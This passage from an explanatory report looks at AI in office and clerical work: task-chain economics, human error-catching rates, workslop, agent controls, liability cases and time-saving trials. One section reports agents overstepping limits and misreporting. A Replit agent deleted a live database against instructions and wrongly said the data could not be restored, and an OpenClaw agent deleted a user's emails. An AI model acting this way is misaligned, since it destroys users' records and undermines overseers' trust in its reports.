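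The evidence that fragmentation reduces AI use is mixed. In the business processes, a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps that involve AI, holding the share of exposed steps constant. In the occupations, the researchers found no detectable effect. On a page last updated in June 2026, Demirer and colleagues still summarised the evidence as showing that dispersion lowers AI use at the level of jobs. They are more cautious in the October 2026 version, where they attribute the difference between the two results to the better record of step order in the business processes. That is plausible, but the size of the effect in the business processes also depends on how strictly the researchers matched process steps to O*NET tasks. It ranged from −0.11 to −0.63 across the cut-offs they tried.

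GPT-5-mini's ordering of steps deserves particular caution. When the researchers shuffled 345 documented groups of process steps and asked the model to restore the order, it got 24% of the groups entirely right. It put about 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The correlation with the documented order was 0.53, where 1 means identical.

They also tested the model on records of 215,715 real cases from a police force, a hospital, a lender and a university. For pairs of steps with a clear order, it got the order right 96% of the time for traffic fines, but only 56% for payment requests and 49% for domestic travel claims, which are ordinary clerical workflows. In the travel claims, the model put "Request Payment" first, apparently reading it as the employee's claim. That step is actually the finance system's request to pay out the money, which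 comes near the end.

Random mistakes in the order would probably make a real pattern harder to see. It would be worse if a language model put tasks next to each other because their descriptions sound alike. People also tend to use AI for similar tasks, so this would create clusters where none exist. The business processes avoid this problem because people wrote down the order. However, the researchers assigned AI use to those processes by matching the wording of each step to an O*NET task. Neighbouring steps often have similar wording, so some of the clustering could still come from the method.

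Even if the steps were ordered perfectly, the data wouldn't show that anyone uses AI chains. A step is counted as an AI step whether a person delegated it to Claude or worked through it with Claude, so three neighbouring steps that someone checked one by one look the same as a chain with a single check. When the researchers looked only at automated use, the effect of neighbouring steps was smaller and often statistically insignificant. They describe all the results as associations, not causal effects. The evidence fits the chain model, but it also fits the simpler idea that people who use AI for one step tend to use it for the next.

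### When the remaining work matters more

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) start from the same objection to treating tasks separately, but they focus on what the worker does with the time that automation frees. An O-ring is the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer used the name in 1993 for production in which one bad part can ruin the whole product. In such a model, the value of the output is found by multiplying together the qualities of all the tasks.

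Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a worker who divides a fixed number of hours evenly among tasks, where the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes over one task at some fixed quality, the worker spends more time on each of the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

For example, suppose an assistant spends an hour on each of five tasks, and each has a quality of 1, so the output is also 1. A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 0.8. The assistant now has an hour and a quarter for each of the other four, and their quality rises to 1.25. The output is 0.8 × 1.25⁴ = 1.95, almost double, even though the machine does its task worse than she did. The output would rise as long as the machine's quality was above 0.41.

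The doubling comes from assuming that 25% more time makes work 25% better. This is reasonable for planning a difficult event or calming an angry client, within limits, but a clerk who spends longer typing an invoice doesn't type it much better. If an extra 15 minutes improved each remaining task by only 5%, output would be 0.8 × 1.05⁴ = 0.97, slightly less than before.

The two models also treat the freed time differently, which largely explains why they suggest different effects on pay. Demirer and colleagues count each minute saved as a saving for the firm. They assume that in the long run pay depends on the skills a job requires, and someone who checks a chain needs only the skill to check its last step. Chains can therefore lower the pay for a job. Gans and Goldfarb assume that the worker keeps the time and uses it to do her remaining tasks better. Those tasks then become more valuable,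 and her pay can rise as long as the machines can't do everything.

Which view is closer to the truth for a clerk depends on whether the office has better work for her. An executive assistant who no longer takes minutes may have plenty of it. An accounts clerk in a firm that receives 300 invoices a month may not, because cheaper processing doesn't create more invoices. Imas notes that, in general, when demand barely responds to a lower price, firms need fewer workers, even if each one produces more and earns more.

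He also argues that jobs with few tasks are most at risk. A firm has little reason to spend $10 million automating one task when 19 others still need a person, but it has a strong reason when that task is the last one, because it then saves the whole wage. By this reasoning, a data entry keyer is in a weaker position than a secretary, even if AI can do the same share of both jobs today.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans suggests that displacement may be more direct in clerical work than in medicine or management, but says much depends on which tasks are automated. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the exceptions and the conversations with clients remain. Fewer people may then qualify for the job, so wages can rise while employment falls. If software does the difficult part instead, more people can do what is left, and wages can fall.

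Firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board. A cleaner would do it for less, but finding and briefing one mid-lecture would take longer than wiping. Many managers presumably book their own meetings for the same reason. AI reduces the skill that a broad job requires, which favours giving one person more tasks, but it can also make work easier to hand over, for instance by writing the summary for the next person, which favours narrower jobs. The researchers therefore make no prediction about whether clerical jobs will become broader or narrower.

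### What this means for exposure scores

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that simply add up task scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. If half the tasks in a job are exposed to automation, the worker may spend her time on the other half and become more valuable.

The chain model suggests the indices can also be wrong in the other direction. An exposure score would probably mark the budget choice in the invoice example as safe, since AI gets it right only 30% of the time, yet AI does it in the cheapest arrangement. The copying and drafting in the alternating office would count as exposed, but the clerk still does them by hand. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that ignoring the redesign of jobs can bias estimates either way, so researchers have to measure how jobs change.

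### Assumptions the two models share

Both models multiply across steps, so one bad step can spoil everything. This suits a payment, where a wrong account number makes the correct amount useless, but it suits meeting notes badly, since a clumsy sentence does little harm to the rest. Multiplying also leaves out repairs. In the invoice example, a clerk who finds the wrong budget would probably correct it rather than ask the AI to do the whole job again. If she could see which step was wrong and fix only that one by hand, the average time would be about 10 minutes instead of 15.6. Chains would then be more attractive than Demirer and colleagues calculate, at least where mistakes are easy to locate.

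Both models also assume that AI does a step equally well whatever else it has to do, but Zhao's experiments suggest that its reliability can fall in a longer job. The invoice chain has an overall success rate of about 26%, and would remain cheaper than the step-by-step arrangement down to about 11%. The copying and drafting chain has less room, and would stop being worthwhile if its success rate fell from 49% to below 37.5%.

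Both models start from a fixed list of tasks. But using agents adds tasks, such as writing instructions and keeping the rules up to date, and offices can remove others. If a supplier sends its invoices as structured data that the accounting system can read directly, nobody has to copy them, and an ordinary script can do the matching.

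## Who checks the agent's work, and who pays for its mistakes?

The break-even examples assumed that a check catches 80% of wrong results, and Demirer and colleagues assume that it catches all of them. In recent experiments, people caught between a third and a little over half of unflagged AI errors. Someone who skips the check often loses little, because most of the harm from a missed error falls on the employer, a colleague or a customer.

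### How often people catch AI errors

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm checked the answers of an AI agent that looks things up on the web. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes per answer and free use of a browser. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, and 77% with a new display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence.

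The improvement came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the new display, they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a seven-point scale, versus 3.6 for the other). A check took just under four minutes with both.

In an earlier round, the agent had to compare annual passes with day tickets for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium. In six of twelve attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. Reasonable steps are weak evidence that an answer is right, because an agent that uses the old exchange rate in the Meridian task follows the same steps as one that uses the new rate.

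Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained an error that passed the automatic tests, and participants knew the tests covered only the basics. They fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

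A visible failure made people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task right after an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit what a participant said in the preliminary interviews: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Experts also miss errors in AI agents' work. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the participants missed the errors, and doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* puts the average miss rate at two thirds. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

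Checks can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites a finding that having clinicians check speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is probably because the clinicians were in the room and remembered what the patient said, whereas the people in the other experiments had to find out the truth for themselves. Offices can copy this by having someone who attended the meeting check the minutes, and the person who ordered the goods check the invoice. Even then, omissions remain hard to spot.

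How well people catch an AI's errors also depends on how the office sets up the check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports, a task close to checking data entry. People corrected fewer errors when a correction meant extra work. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it. Researchers call over-reliance on automated systems "automation bias", and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. An office that makes its clerks fill in a form for every rejected invoice is likely to get fewer rejections, even if the invoices are no better.

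Spreadsheet users behave similarly. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), a spreadsheet assistant, participants did very little testing, and evaluators found formula errors in the results.

### Why a sensible worker may skip the check

People also skip checks for reasons other than inattention. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker decides whether to delegate a job and how much effort to put into checking the result. She weighs her own gain from a correct result against her own loss from a wrong one and the effort involved. Her employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

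In the worked example, the worker gains 8 points from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one, a difference of 14 points. For the employer, the difference is 26 points. The worker gets 75% of jobs right and the AI 65%.

Suppose a clerk is poor at spotting errors and a job takes her 1 point of effort by hand. Delegating it would save her that point but lower the chance of a correct result by 10 percentage points, a loss to her of 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points, so she does the job herself. The firm then buys a better AI that gets 70% right. Delegating now loses her only 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points, so she hands the job over, and she doesn't check the result because her checks find too few errors to justify the effort. The share of correct results falls from 75% to 70%. The employer loses 0.05 × 26 = 1.3 points and gets back 0.3 from the effort she saves, so the better AI leaves it 1 point worse off.

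The loss in this example arises because the clerk and her employer value a correct result differently, not because she overestimates the AI. It occurs when the AI is nearly as accurate as she is and disappears once the AI is at least as accurate.

A slower clerk, for whom the job costs 2 points by hand, delegates even when the AI gets only 65% right. She checks at 44% of full effort if a full-effort check would catch a third of the AI's errors, but doesn't check at all if it would catch only a quarter. The faster clerk works by hand until a full-effort check would catch about 41% of errors, then switches abruptly to delegating and checking at about three quarters of full effort. At the switch, the share of correct results falls from 75% to 74%, so a little more skill at checking can also leave the employer worse off.

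Huang and colleagues apply the model to data on doctors reading chest X-rays. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases right without the AI and 15 with it, while her average time fell from 173 seconds to 117. This is the risk the model describes, but the evidence is one person and a difference of two cases. The model's logic is better supported than its description of how offices work.

One remedy in the model is to pay workers for checking as well as for good results. More workers then check, and AI lowers quality in a narrower range of cases. But the employer has to be able to see that a check took place, and a record that a worker had a file open for four minutes doesn't show that she read it.

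### Does checking stay expensive while the work gets cheap?

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the problem will grow. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. The cost of verifying the result is the checker's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result was right and divided by the checker's experience. More computing power doesn't reduce this cost. Agents can therefore take on more and more tasks that people can't afford to check, and firms deploy the agents anyway because each firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the harm.

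It is useful to sort clerical tasks by how long their errors take to be noticed. People will notice a double-booked meeting within days, but a wrong tax code may stay hidden until an audit two years later. Each takes a minute to enter, but an unnoticed error in the tax code is far more expensive.

However, the claim that checking stays expensive is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as human verification only until someone can turn it into a measurable test, then reclassify it as work a machine can do. Many clerical checks, such as the automatic tests on invoices, count as machine work under this definition. The cost formulas are also assumed rather than measured.

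When errors follow a pattern, checking a small sample can often reveal them. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) suggests that AI may reduce small slips such as typing mistakes but repeat systematic errors. Suppose an agent enters 1,000 invoices and a clerk checks 30 at random, which takes about two hours, compared with 67 hours to check them all. She will miss nearly all isolated mistakes. But if one misunderstanding has spoiled 10% of the invoices, the chance that her sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

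A second agent can also check the first one's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because AI systems share blind spots. Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93, so their blind spots overlap only partly. The seven errors that they all missed were omissions.

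Litvak didn't count false alarms, which take up a person's time. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker also found 60% of 90 planted errors.

If those rates held for the 1,000 invoices and 50 were wrong, the checker would flag 30 of the wrong ones and about six correct ones. A clerk could read all 36 in under two and a half hours. Twenty errors would remain, about as many as if she had read every invoice and caught 60% of the errors, the average for Panko's spreadsheet inspectors. But the papers had more than four mistakes each, and a larger share of the flags will be false where errors are rarer. Even if nine in ten flags were false, she would read 300 invoices instead of 1,000.

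Relying on the second agent alone would be a mistake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of food-benefit payments in the United States. When people reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors, even if the AI found every error it was able to detect. When the AI found only 60% of those errors but staff also did some ordinary reviews, 25 met it. The ordinary reviews found kinds of error that the AI could not detect.

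### Workslop

When nobody checks a document, a colleague often has to deal with its mistakes. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. They say it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", as quoted by Gizmodo. They surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each case took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a firm of 10,000.

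Those two figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since $186 × 12 × 4,000 is about $8.9 million. A more serious problem is that most of the two hours isn't due to AI. Alex Liebscher, a research scientist at BetterUp, told the accounting magazine AB that recipients spent about 20 minutes more than if the sender had not used AI. If so, the extra cost is about a sixth of the headline figure, or $1.5 million a year.

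The survey also doesn't count any time the sender saved. If the sender saved an hour and the recipient lost 20 minutes, the firm still gained time overall. The time lost is based on people's own estimates, and the dollar cost is based on the salaries they reported, according to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*. Recipients also had to guess whether a bad memo came from AI. BetterUp sells training that it presents as a remedy.

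The damage to working relationships may matter as much as the lost time. Of the respondents, 53% were annoyed to receive such work, and close to half saw the sender as less creative and reliable afterwards.

### When an agent damages the records

An agent with access to live records can destroy them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a programming agent from Replit had deleted his company's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

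In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar problem with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She had told it to ask before acting, but it began deleting emails from her inbox, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. By her account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction in the process.

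Two people's accounts can't show how often such things happen. Both people had given the agent a clear instruction and relied on it as a safeguard. An instruction is part of the text that the model reads, and the model may lose it or fail to follow it. If the agent's account has no permission to delete, the agent can't delete anything even when that happens. Restricting permissions also limits the harm from hostile text in incoming messages, which can misdirect an agent that reads them.

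### What controls cost in human time

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, such as emailing someone outside the organization. Most controls on office agents follow some form of this principle. The times below are rough guesses for a small office.

| Control | What it prevents | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts, a person sends | Wrong messages leaving the firm | 2 to 4 minutes per message |
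| A person approves payments | Money going to the wrong place | About 5 minutes per payment |
| Spending limits and a list of approved suppliers | Large losses from one mistake | An hour to set up, then a few minutes per exception |
| Access limits | Damage to records outside the workflow | An hour or two per workflow, and more when the work changes |
| Separation of duties | One party both creating and approving a payment | A second person's time for each payment |
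| Logs and backups | Nothing at the time, but they allow repairs | Almost none until something goes wrong, then hours |

A Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages between patients and their doctors found that editing an AI draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. In live hospital trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, staff rarely used AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Office clerks' replies are usually simpler than doctors', so AI drafts should save them time more often.

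Approvals are also useful only if the person giving them checks the work carefully. If a check takes four minutes, one person can do 120 in an eight-hour day without a break, while an agent can produce far more work than that. Tomašev and colleagues call the number of agents that one person can reliably oversee an open question. A firm can avoid overloading the reviewer by requiring approval only where it matters. For example, approving 100 payments a month at five minutes each takes more than eight hours, but approving only the 20 above a certain amount takes less than two.

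Separation of duties is an old bookkeeping rule that the person who adds a supplier or enters an invoice may not also approve the payment. An agent that does both breaks the rule. A person, or at least a different model, should approve the payment, because a copy of the same model tends to make the same mistakes.

Logs cost the least but provide less oversight than they appear to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collects users' accounts of failures such as agents overstepping their authority and misreporting what they did, concludes that showing people raw logs of an agent's actions doesn't ensure effective oversight. The logs are long and few people read them. They are most useful after a mistake, for finding which records the agent changed and restoring them from a backup.

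### Who answers for the mistake

The best-known ruling on an AI's mistake in office work is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and it argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

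This was a small claim, and the ruling does not bind other courts. It concerned only wrong information, but agents can also place orders and accept offers. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A firm whose agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 may therefore have to pay for them, unless the seller should have noticed the mistake.

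Newer cases mostly concern people who passed on AI output unchecked. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers have a professional duty to check such research against authoritative sources, whoever did it. Deloitte's Australian firm used AI to help write a government report that contained invented references, and in October 2025 it agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee.

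In each of these cases, the loss or the blame fell on the business or professional who relied on the AI, not on the company that made it. Suppliers usually limit by contract what a customer can recover from them. Inside the firm, workers tend to accept the blame. In *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025), users of Microsoft's office assistant overwhelmingly agreed that whoever uses its output must make sure it is right. One of them said, "I should be accountable for not checking the result."

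Making workers accountable gives them a larger stake in the result, which can lead them to check more in Huang and colleagues' model, but it doesn't give them more time to check. A manager who expects a clerk to approve 300 results a day allows her about a minute and a half for each, less than half the time Grunde-McLaughlin's participants took to catch just over half of the errors.

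## How much time and money does AI save in office work?

In the most rigorous trial to date, office workers with access to an AI assistant spent about 1.4 fewer hours a week on email than colleagues without it, and the rest of their working week barely changed. User surveys and studies by AI companies report larger savings, but their comparisons are weaker. In Denmark, workers reported saving time, but this did not change their pay or recorded hours.

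### Microsoft's Copilot trial

Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an AI assistant to office programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word. It can summarise an email thread, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a video meeting. The person still chooses each step and sends the result, so the trial measured assistance rather than delegation.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms that joined the experiment between September 2023 and October 2024. The experiment randomly gave half of the workers a Copilot licence, and the firms kept to this assignment for six months. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the two groups are good evidence of Copilot's effects. Microsoft's software also recorded how long people spent in each program, so the study didn't need workers to estimate how much time they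 had saved.

Many people with a licence hardly used Copilot. Licence holders used it in 41% of the weeks on average, and 10% never opened it. The researchers therefore estimate two effects. They estimate the effect of the offer by comparing everyone who got a licence, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. For the effect on users, they assume that people who ignored Copilot saved nothing and attribute the whole saving to those who used it.

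In the study's newest revision, people with a Copilot licence spent an average of about 1.4 hours (12%) less per week in Outlook, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. The 80% who used Copilot in the second half of the trial spent about two hours (17%) less. The two results roughly agree, because if 100 licence holders save 140 hours in total and 20 of them save nothing, the other 80 save an average of 1.75 hours each.

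Earlier versions gave quite different figures for users:

| Version | Saved per week by everyone with a licence | Saved per week by users |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.4 hours | 3 hours (25%) |
| May 2025 | 1.3 hours (11%) | 3.6 hours (31%) |
| Newest revision | 1.4 hours (12%) | 2 hours (17%) |

The estimated effect of offering Copilot hardly changed, but the estimated effect on users depends on who counts as a user. In May 2025, Dillon and colleagues counted only people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks. The two May figures imply that about 36% of licence holders qualified, and the calculation attributed all licence holders' savings to them. Someone who used Copilot one week in three probably saved some time too, so the estimate of 3.6 hours is almost certainly too high. A firm considering licences for a whole department should use the effect of the offer, since it can't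 know in advance who will ignore the tool.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a separate report on the experiment also published in April, found a saving of only 12 minutes a week across everyone with a licence. It measured the time people spent reading individual emails, which is a small part of their time in Outlook.

### What changed besides email

People with Copilot answered about as many emails as before and were no slower to reply. In the May 2025 figures, regular users also cut the time they spent on email outside working hours from 2.2 hours a week to about 1.4. That reduction accounts for nearly a quarter of the total time they saved, and it benefits the worker more than the employer, who usually doesn't pay for those hours.

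People used Copilot most in Teams, but it didn't shorten their meetings. Participants spent about 5.2 hours a week in Teams meetings, and Copilot increased this by a statistically insignificant five minutes. Regular users finished documents that several people worked on about 25% sooner, in about nine days of elapsed time instead of twelve, but they did not complete noticeably more documents. The newest revision also finds no clear change in how many tasks people did or which ones.

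Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed what they could change alone. A worker can reorganise her own inbox, but shortening a meeting needs everyone's agreement. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a Copilot licence. This explanation is plausible, though the trial offers little direct support for it. Participants with more licensed colleagues showed no measurable difference in behaviour, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot, which may be too few to change how a team works.

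How much people used AI depended more on their employer than on the kind of work they did. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. The firm alone explained about a quarter of the variation in use between people, while their previous habits in Outlook, Teams and Word explained 12%. The researchers couldn't tell why firms differed, but training and management are obvious possible reasons.

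There are several reasons for caution. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft at the time, although they had full discretion over the results. The firms had volunteered to be early adopters. Some people without a licence surely used ChatGPT, which would make Copilot's effect look smaller than the effect of AI as a whole. Time in Outlook is an imperfect measure of work, since someone who reads an inbox summary in Copilot's separate chat window appears to have spent less time on email. The trial is also old for this field, and today's models would probably save more time.

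A saving of 1.4 hours a week is still worth about $140 a month at a secretary's median wage. Microsoft launched Copilot at $30 per user per month, so on paper the licence pays for itself if it saves 1.3 hours a month.

### Two British evaluations

Twelve British government organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in the last three months of 2024, with 20,000 licences in total. According to Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. The figure comes from a survey in which users chose a range for the time they saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

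The survey had no comparison group, and 7,115 people replied, about 36% of those with a licence. Enthusiasts are more likely to answer such a survey. If the people who didn't reply saved no time, the average saving falls to about nine minutes a day. If they saved half as much as those who replied, it is about 18 minutes. The survey is also a poor guide to clerical work, because only 14 replies came from administrative assistants, the most junior grade.

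The Department for Business and Trade was one of the twelve, and it ran its own, more sceptical evaluation with 1,000 licences. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used diaries in which 300 people recorded what they used Copilot for, how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. Unlike most surveys, it counted the time as lost instead of saved if someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because Copilot was available.

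| Task | Cases | Minutes saved, as reported | Minutes saved, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report or briefing | 114 | 90 | 78 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 233 | 72 | 42 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 120 | 36 |
| Summarising emails | 152 | 36 | 12 |
| Writing an email | 165 | 12 | 12 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −36 |

The correction removes 70% of the reported saving on data analysis and two thirds of the saving on email summaries. It may sometimes go too far, because it treats every additional task as worthless. The minutes of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up can still be useful. Even after the correction, the figures depend on people's guesses about how long a task would have taken by hand.

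To test those guesses, the evaluators watched six people with Copilot and five without it do the same short tasks. The Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. They wrote emails 13 seconds faster. Their Excel work took 25 minutes instead of 21 and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, against 2.7 for the others, although the diaries had recorded a time saving on data analysis. They finished their slides nearly eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much less accurate. With so few people, differences in skill could explain any one of these results, so they mainly show that a diary entry can be wrong even about whether Copilot saves time.

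The department's usage data give another reason to doubt the 26-minute figure. Its staff averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or a little more than one a day. To save 26 minutes a day, each action would have had to save them about 23 minutes. That is believable for drafting a report but not for writing a short email.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved with Copilot had improved productivity, and colleagues without a licence hadn't noticed any improvement either. The evaluators say they collected little data on the question, so the finding doesn't show that Copilot has no effect on productivity. Some participants said they spent the saved time on higher-value work, and others mentioned training or a lunchtime walk.

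Even an honest estimate of time saved counts only the time of the person who makes it. It leaves out the time colleagues lose to workslop and doesn't show whether the work was as good as it would have been without AI.

### What AI does for accountants

Bookkeeping is closer to clerical work than the mixed office jobs in the Copilot trial. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT combined a survey of 277 accountants with records of hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. A company that sells AI-based accounting software supplied the records, and nearly all the surveyed accountants used that software or worked for a partner firm, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a post on an economist's blog, Sex, Drugs and Economics, that quotes the paper at length.

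Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't, but CFO Brew (2025) notes that the number of different clients they served overall did not differ significantly. An accountant with 20 clients might work on ten of them in a week without AI and on 15 or 16 with it. Her clients would hear from her more often, but she would have no more clients to bill. Sex, Drugs and Economics also quotes a finding that AI users logged more billable hours, so some of the extra contact probably brought in money.

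Heavy users also spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week. They used that time to communicate with clients and check quality, so the firm's wage bill stayed the same.

Firms that used AI finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, a reduction of roughly a third from the 21.6 days or so that the average firm needed after the end of the month. Their ledgers also used 12% more separate accounts. For example, a firm might record bonuses and benefits separately instead of putting them under payroll. The researchers treat this as better reporting, and it probably is for a manager who wants to know where the money went. But a more detailed ledger isn't necessarily more accurate, because a transaction can still be recorded in the wrong account.

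All these figures are correlations. The firms chose whether to use AI, and a firm that buys new software early may also have better-organised records, younger staff or clients who send their receipts on time, any of which could speed up the monthly close. The survey has the same problem. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* puts the share of daily AI users at only about 10%, which would be fewer than 30 people. That is too few to separate the effect of AI from other differences between early adopters and other accountants.

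Choi and Xie, in the registration of *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), acknowledge this problem and plan an experiment to deal with part of it. They would randomly assign accountants to work with or without AI on tasks such as categorising transactions and reconciling accounts, with about 50 people in each group. In a pilot, the accountants with AI were faster and more accurate. This is better evidence that AI helps with the task itself, but it can't confirm the 7.5 days, because closing a real firm's books also involves waiting for other people.

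More experienced accountants used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which are estimates of a month's income and costs made before any money changes hands. The software gives each suggestion a confidence score, and senior accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions even when the software had flagged them as uncertain. They also gained less from using AI. A firm that gives the tool to its trainees and counts only the hours saved would miss errors in the suggestions they accept, and people are poor at catching AI mistakes even when they try.

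### How much time agents save

An agent that does a whole job should save more time than an assistant that helps with one step. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much more by comparing Perplexity's Search, which answers questions from the web, with its Computer agent, which carries out tasks. The researchers paired Search and Computer sessions that began with nearly identical requests and treated each pair as two attempts at the same job.

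Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The researchers estimate that a matched task takes 36 minutes with Computer, including the person's part, and 269 minutes for a person with only Search. This reduces time by 87% and, by their estimate, cost by 94%. Cost falls further than time because the agent is working for most of the 36 minutes, and its time is cheaper than a person's.

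The 269 minutes is an estimate. Search runs for about half a minute, so almost all of that time is for work a person would have to do afterwards, such as reading the sources, building the spreadsheet and writing the text. Perplexity's records don't show work done in other programs. The study also assumes that two people who type the same request want the same thing. Someone who asks Search about competitors' prices may only want three numbers, while someone who asks Computer the same question may expect a finished table. The 269 minutes would then be the time for a job the Search user never meant to do.

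Even if the task really took half as long by hand, about 135 minutes, Computer would still cut the time by 73%. Checking the results and redoing failed ones could reduce the saving more. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals spent about 27% as long reviewing an AI's work as they would have spent doing the job. At that rate, reviewing a 269-minute task would take 73 minutes, which would raise the total from 36 minutes to 109 and lower the saving from 87% to 59%. If four results in ten were also unusable and somebody had to start again by hand, the average would be about 217 minutes, a saving of only 20%. The 36 minutes may already include some checking, since people's follow-up requests to Computer in the study shifted towards verification. Users also expressed dissatisfaction 55% less often per request than with Search, although satisfied users may still have received wrong answers.

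Perplexity employees took part in the research and the company supplied the data, so 87% is best read as an optimistic figure for tasks that suit the agent. People also used Computer for kinds of work they had hardly attempted with Search. That is a benefit, but as in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, using AI for a task that nobody would have done by hand saves a clerk no time.

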